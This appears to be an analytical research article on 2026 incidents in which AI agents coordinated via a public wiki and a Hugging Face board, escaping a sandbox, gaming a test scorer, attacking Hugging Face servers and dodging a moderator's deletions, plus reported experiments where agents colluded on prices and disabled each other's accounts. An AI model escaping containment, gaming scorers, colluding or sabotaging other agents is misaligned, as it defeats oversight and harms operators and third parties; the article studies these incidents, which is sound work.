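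The published findings cover roughly 18,000 posts, according to the news site tbreak. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts came from 3,700 self-given names, or about five posts per name. The number of agents is unknown, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so OpenAI's acknowledgment of the wiki incident, reported in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), is better evidence of where the agents came from.

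The agents' reaction to a moderator is a good sign of coordination. On June 19, they noticed that someone was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ, and one agent posted a notice telling readers where to look if the original page disappeared. An agent working only on its own answer would have had no reason to tell others where the copy was.

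Outside researchers have only the posts, without the reasoning behind them or a record of which agents read which posts. Many posts may have been one-way. An agent that leaves an answer and then finishes its task helps later agents but can't adjust to what they do.

### One group or two

Researchers believe that the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers were separate swarms. The reason, according to a later Fortune article (2026), is that the wiki agents had authorized web access, while the attackers had broken out of a restricted environment. That difference alone is modest evidence, because a company can run the same model with or without web access. The two groups' tasks and dates are further evidence that they were separate.

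| | Wiki | Hugging Face board |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Timed web research | Hacking test |
| Web access | Authorized | Gained by breaking out |
| Main activity | May 24 to June 22 | July 8 to 13 |
| Typical messages | Answers to research questions | Ways to fool a scorer |

OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym experiments on July 7, after the last burst of posts on DseWiki, so the agents launched in those runs cannot have written the known wiki posts. This is strong evidence of two sets of runs, but it doesn't show that the models were different. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, when the wiki posts began. The dates may also separate the runs less clearly as more sites turn up. Slade Byrd told Fortune that new findings pointed to agent activity both before and after the period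 in the original report.

The Hugging Face agents and the wiki agents probably weren't linked by their similar use of the letter z, since each group had its own reason to choose it. The Hugging Face agents started their messages with "zz", which put them at the top because the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The wiki agents started the names of their backup pages with "ZZZ". The wiki's moderator was deleting pages from the beginning of the alphabet, so "ZZZ" pages would be reached last.

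Willison suggests that training may have taught a model which wiki to use. If so, agents running on that model could have ended up on the same site without ever exchanging a message. A message on one board that relied on information available only on the other would be better evidence of a single group.

Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios, partly by searching for odd names and reused phrases. Most of these finds are small, and most haven't been connected to a company. Shared phrases are also weak evidence of contact, because copies of a model often write the same thing independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,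 attributes this to how similarly such agents behave. A graph linking agents by branch name would show these 18 as a clique with 153 edges.

### What a network of the posts would show

The following is reasoning about how these boards work, not a finding from their data.

If two agents count as linked whenever both use the shared board, the 1,200 agents have 719,400 edges among them, and every agent is linked to every other. The partition with the highest modularity, 0, then puts them all in one group. That group would include the roughly 500 agents that never joined the attack. Narrower definitions of an edge would produce different groups.

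| Edge between two agents | Groups an algorithm might return |
|---|---|
| Both used the board | One group |
| Both posted on the same topic | Topic groups |
| Both posted in the same hour | Time slices |
| One addressed the other | Coordinators and the agents they wrote to |

Groups based on when agents were active could look especially convincing. OpenAI launched its agents in batches. If three batches of 400 had never overlapped, linking agents active in the same hour could give a modularity of 0.67, but the groups would reflect OpenAI's launch schedule. The real batches did overlap, which would lower the score but might not remove the pattern.

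Topic groups would correspond to real projects, but the projects were not separate coalitions, because they shared members and served the same purpose. On July 11, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack on Hugging Face within hours of learning about a new way in. A partition of the whole week has to put each of these agents in one group, even though they worked on more than one project.

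A network of who addressed whom would be the most useful of the four, but its edges would not distinguish an assignment from a veto or a thank-you. PHASEONE[big] might look like a popular Moltbook author with many repliers, but reading twenty of its messages would show that it was handing out work. A network of posts would also leave out any agent that read the board and acted on it without writing anything.

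### Tribes or copies of one model

In an October 2026 article in Fortune, Morris described agents like these as "tribes". *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses the word differently, for types of behavior. It divides agents that make decisions independently into aggressive (27.3%), conservative (24.7%) and opportunistic (48.1%) tribes, and agents in the same tribe may never have had any contact.

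In everyday use, a tribe has lasting members who are loyal to one another and treat outsiders differently. The Hugging Face agents showed something like loyalty. They wrote about their "peers" and the "collective", and some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for others. One agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. But it thought it was giving up little, because it had already seen its flag, expected the scorer to reject it for that reason, and judged that its chances might be close to zero.

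Self-interest also explains much of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. The board also accepted newcomers immediately, and most agents belonged to it for a few days at most. Agents that rediscovered the board after July 13 still picked up its convention for signing messages, but they could have learned it from the written record alone.

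A narrower reading is that these were copies of one model with similar tasks and a shared place to write. About 95% ran on the same model, and many faced the same problem, an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have understood each other's very terse messages because they were copies with similar context. A researcher told them that some training had involved collaborating with other agents, which could explain why agents accepted assignments so readily. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns more generally that misaligned behavior may be correlated across copies of a model.

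This reading explains why so many agents wanted the same thing and were willing to help. The messages are needed to explain how they divided the labor, since identical agents that can't communicate tend to duplicate each other's work. With the messages, the agents count as a coalition because they acted jointly toward a shared goal and adjusted to one another. Calling them a tribe would also imply a lasting identity, for which the evidence is weak.

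### Separating coordination from a common cause

If agents behave alike because of shared training or input, cutting the channel between them should make little difference. Anthropic tried cutting it in a pricing game where three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without any direct channel, by using a public listings board.

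Anthropic calls both results collusion. The private messages are strong evidence of it in the first. In the second, the agents may have followed one another's listed prices, or copies of a model with the same costs may have chosen the same price independently. Hiding the listings would help to distinguish these explanations. Keppo and colleagues did something similar when they limited one agent's view of the market, and the markup fell. Raising one agent's wholesale cost would also help, because the others would change their prices in response only if they were watching that agent's price.

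Removing a communication channel shows its effect only if nothing else changes. Anthropic also compared 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that searched for software security flaws separately. The forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, which is about a third as many per token. But the separate agents were told to search only the core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two approaches did about equally well. The forum group's advantage could therefore come entirely from its freedom to search elsewhere, not from communication.

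The obvious way to test the board's effect in the Hugging Face incident is to give the same agents the same tasks without a board and count how many still attack Hugging Face. The existing transcripts can't replace this experiment because OpenAI selected nearly all of them for contact with the board, which leaves no comparison group. They show that participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on July 11, after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

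Another way to detect coordination is to change one agent and watch the others, and accidents sometimes create this kind of test. One agent, at another's urging, tried to force a reset of its own environment and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, others grew concerned and told everyone not to repeat the experiment, which shows they had been following it. In a larger accident, at about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators, and the attack died down. Because many ordinary participants also stopped, this doesn't show how much the rest depended on their coordinators. A planned test would stop one coordinator and, in another run, an equally active agent that gave no assignments.

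Agents can respond to each other without cooperating. In another of its experiments, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. They constantly adjusted to one another while pursuing incompatible goals. Some runs ended in a truce, including 98% of those with the model Mythos 5.

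Checking what each agent knew, and when, can distinguish copying from independent invention even after the event. On July 9, a Hugging Face agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one because the main list had become too crowded. Wijk and colleagues believe that it did not get the idea from the first agent. About eight hours later, a third mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had looked at it, written that it would use the new convention and made its own. So the same behavior arose at least twice independently and then spread by copying, which counting mailboxes would not have shown.

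The agents' own accounts of such events can be wrong. The agent that founded the board apparently concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had shown them how. The order of events is more reliable, but only if the times are accurate. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent checked a clock. When tested on known times, the estimates had a median error of 12 seconds, which is small enough to order events seven minutes apart. Where agents rarely checked a clock, estimates could be hours off, and an agent's written reasoning about what it had just read is better evidence than the estimated time.
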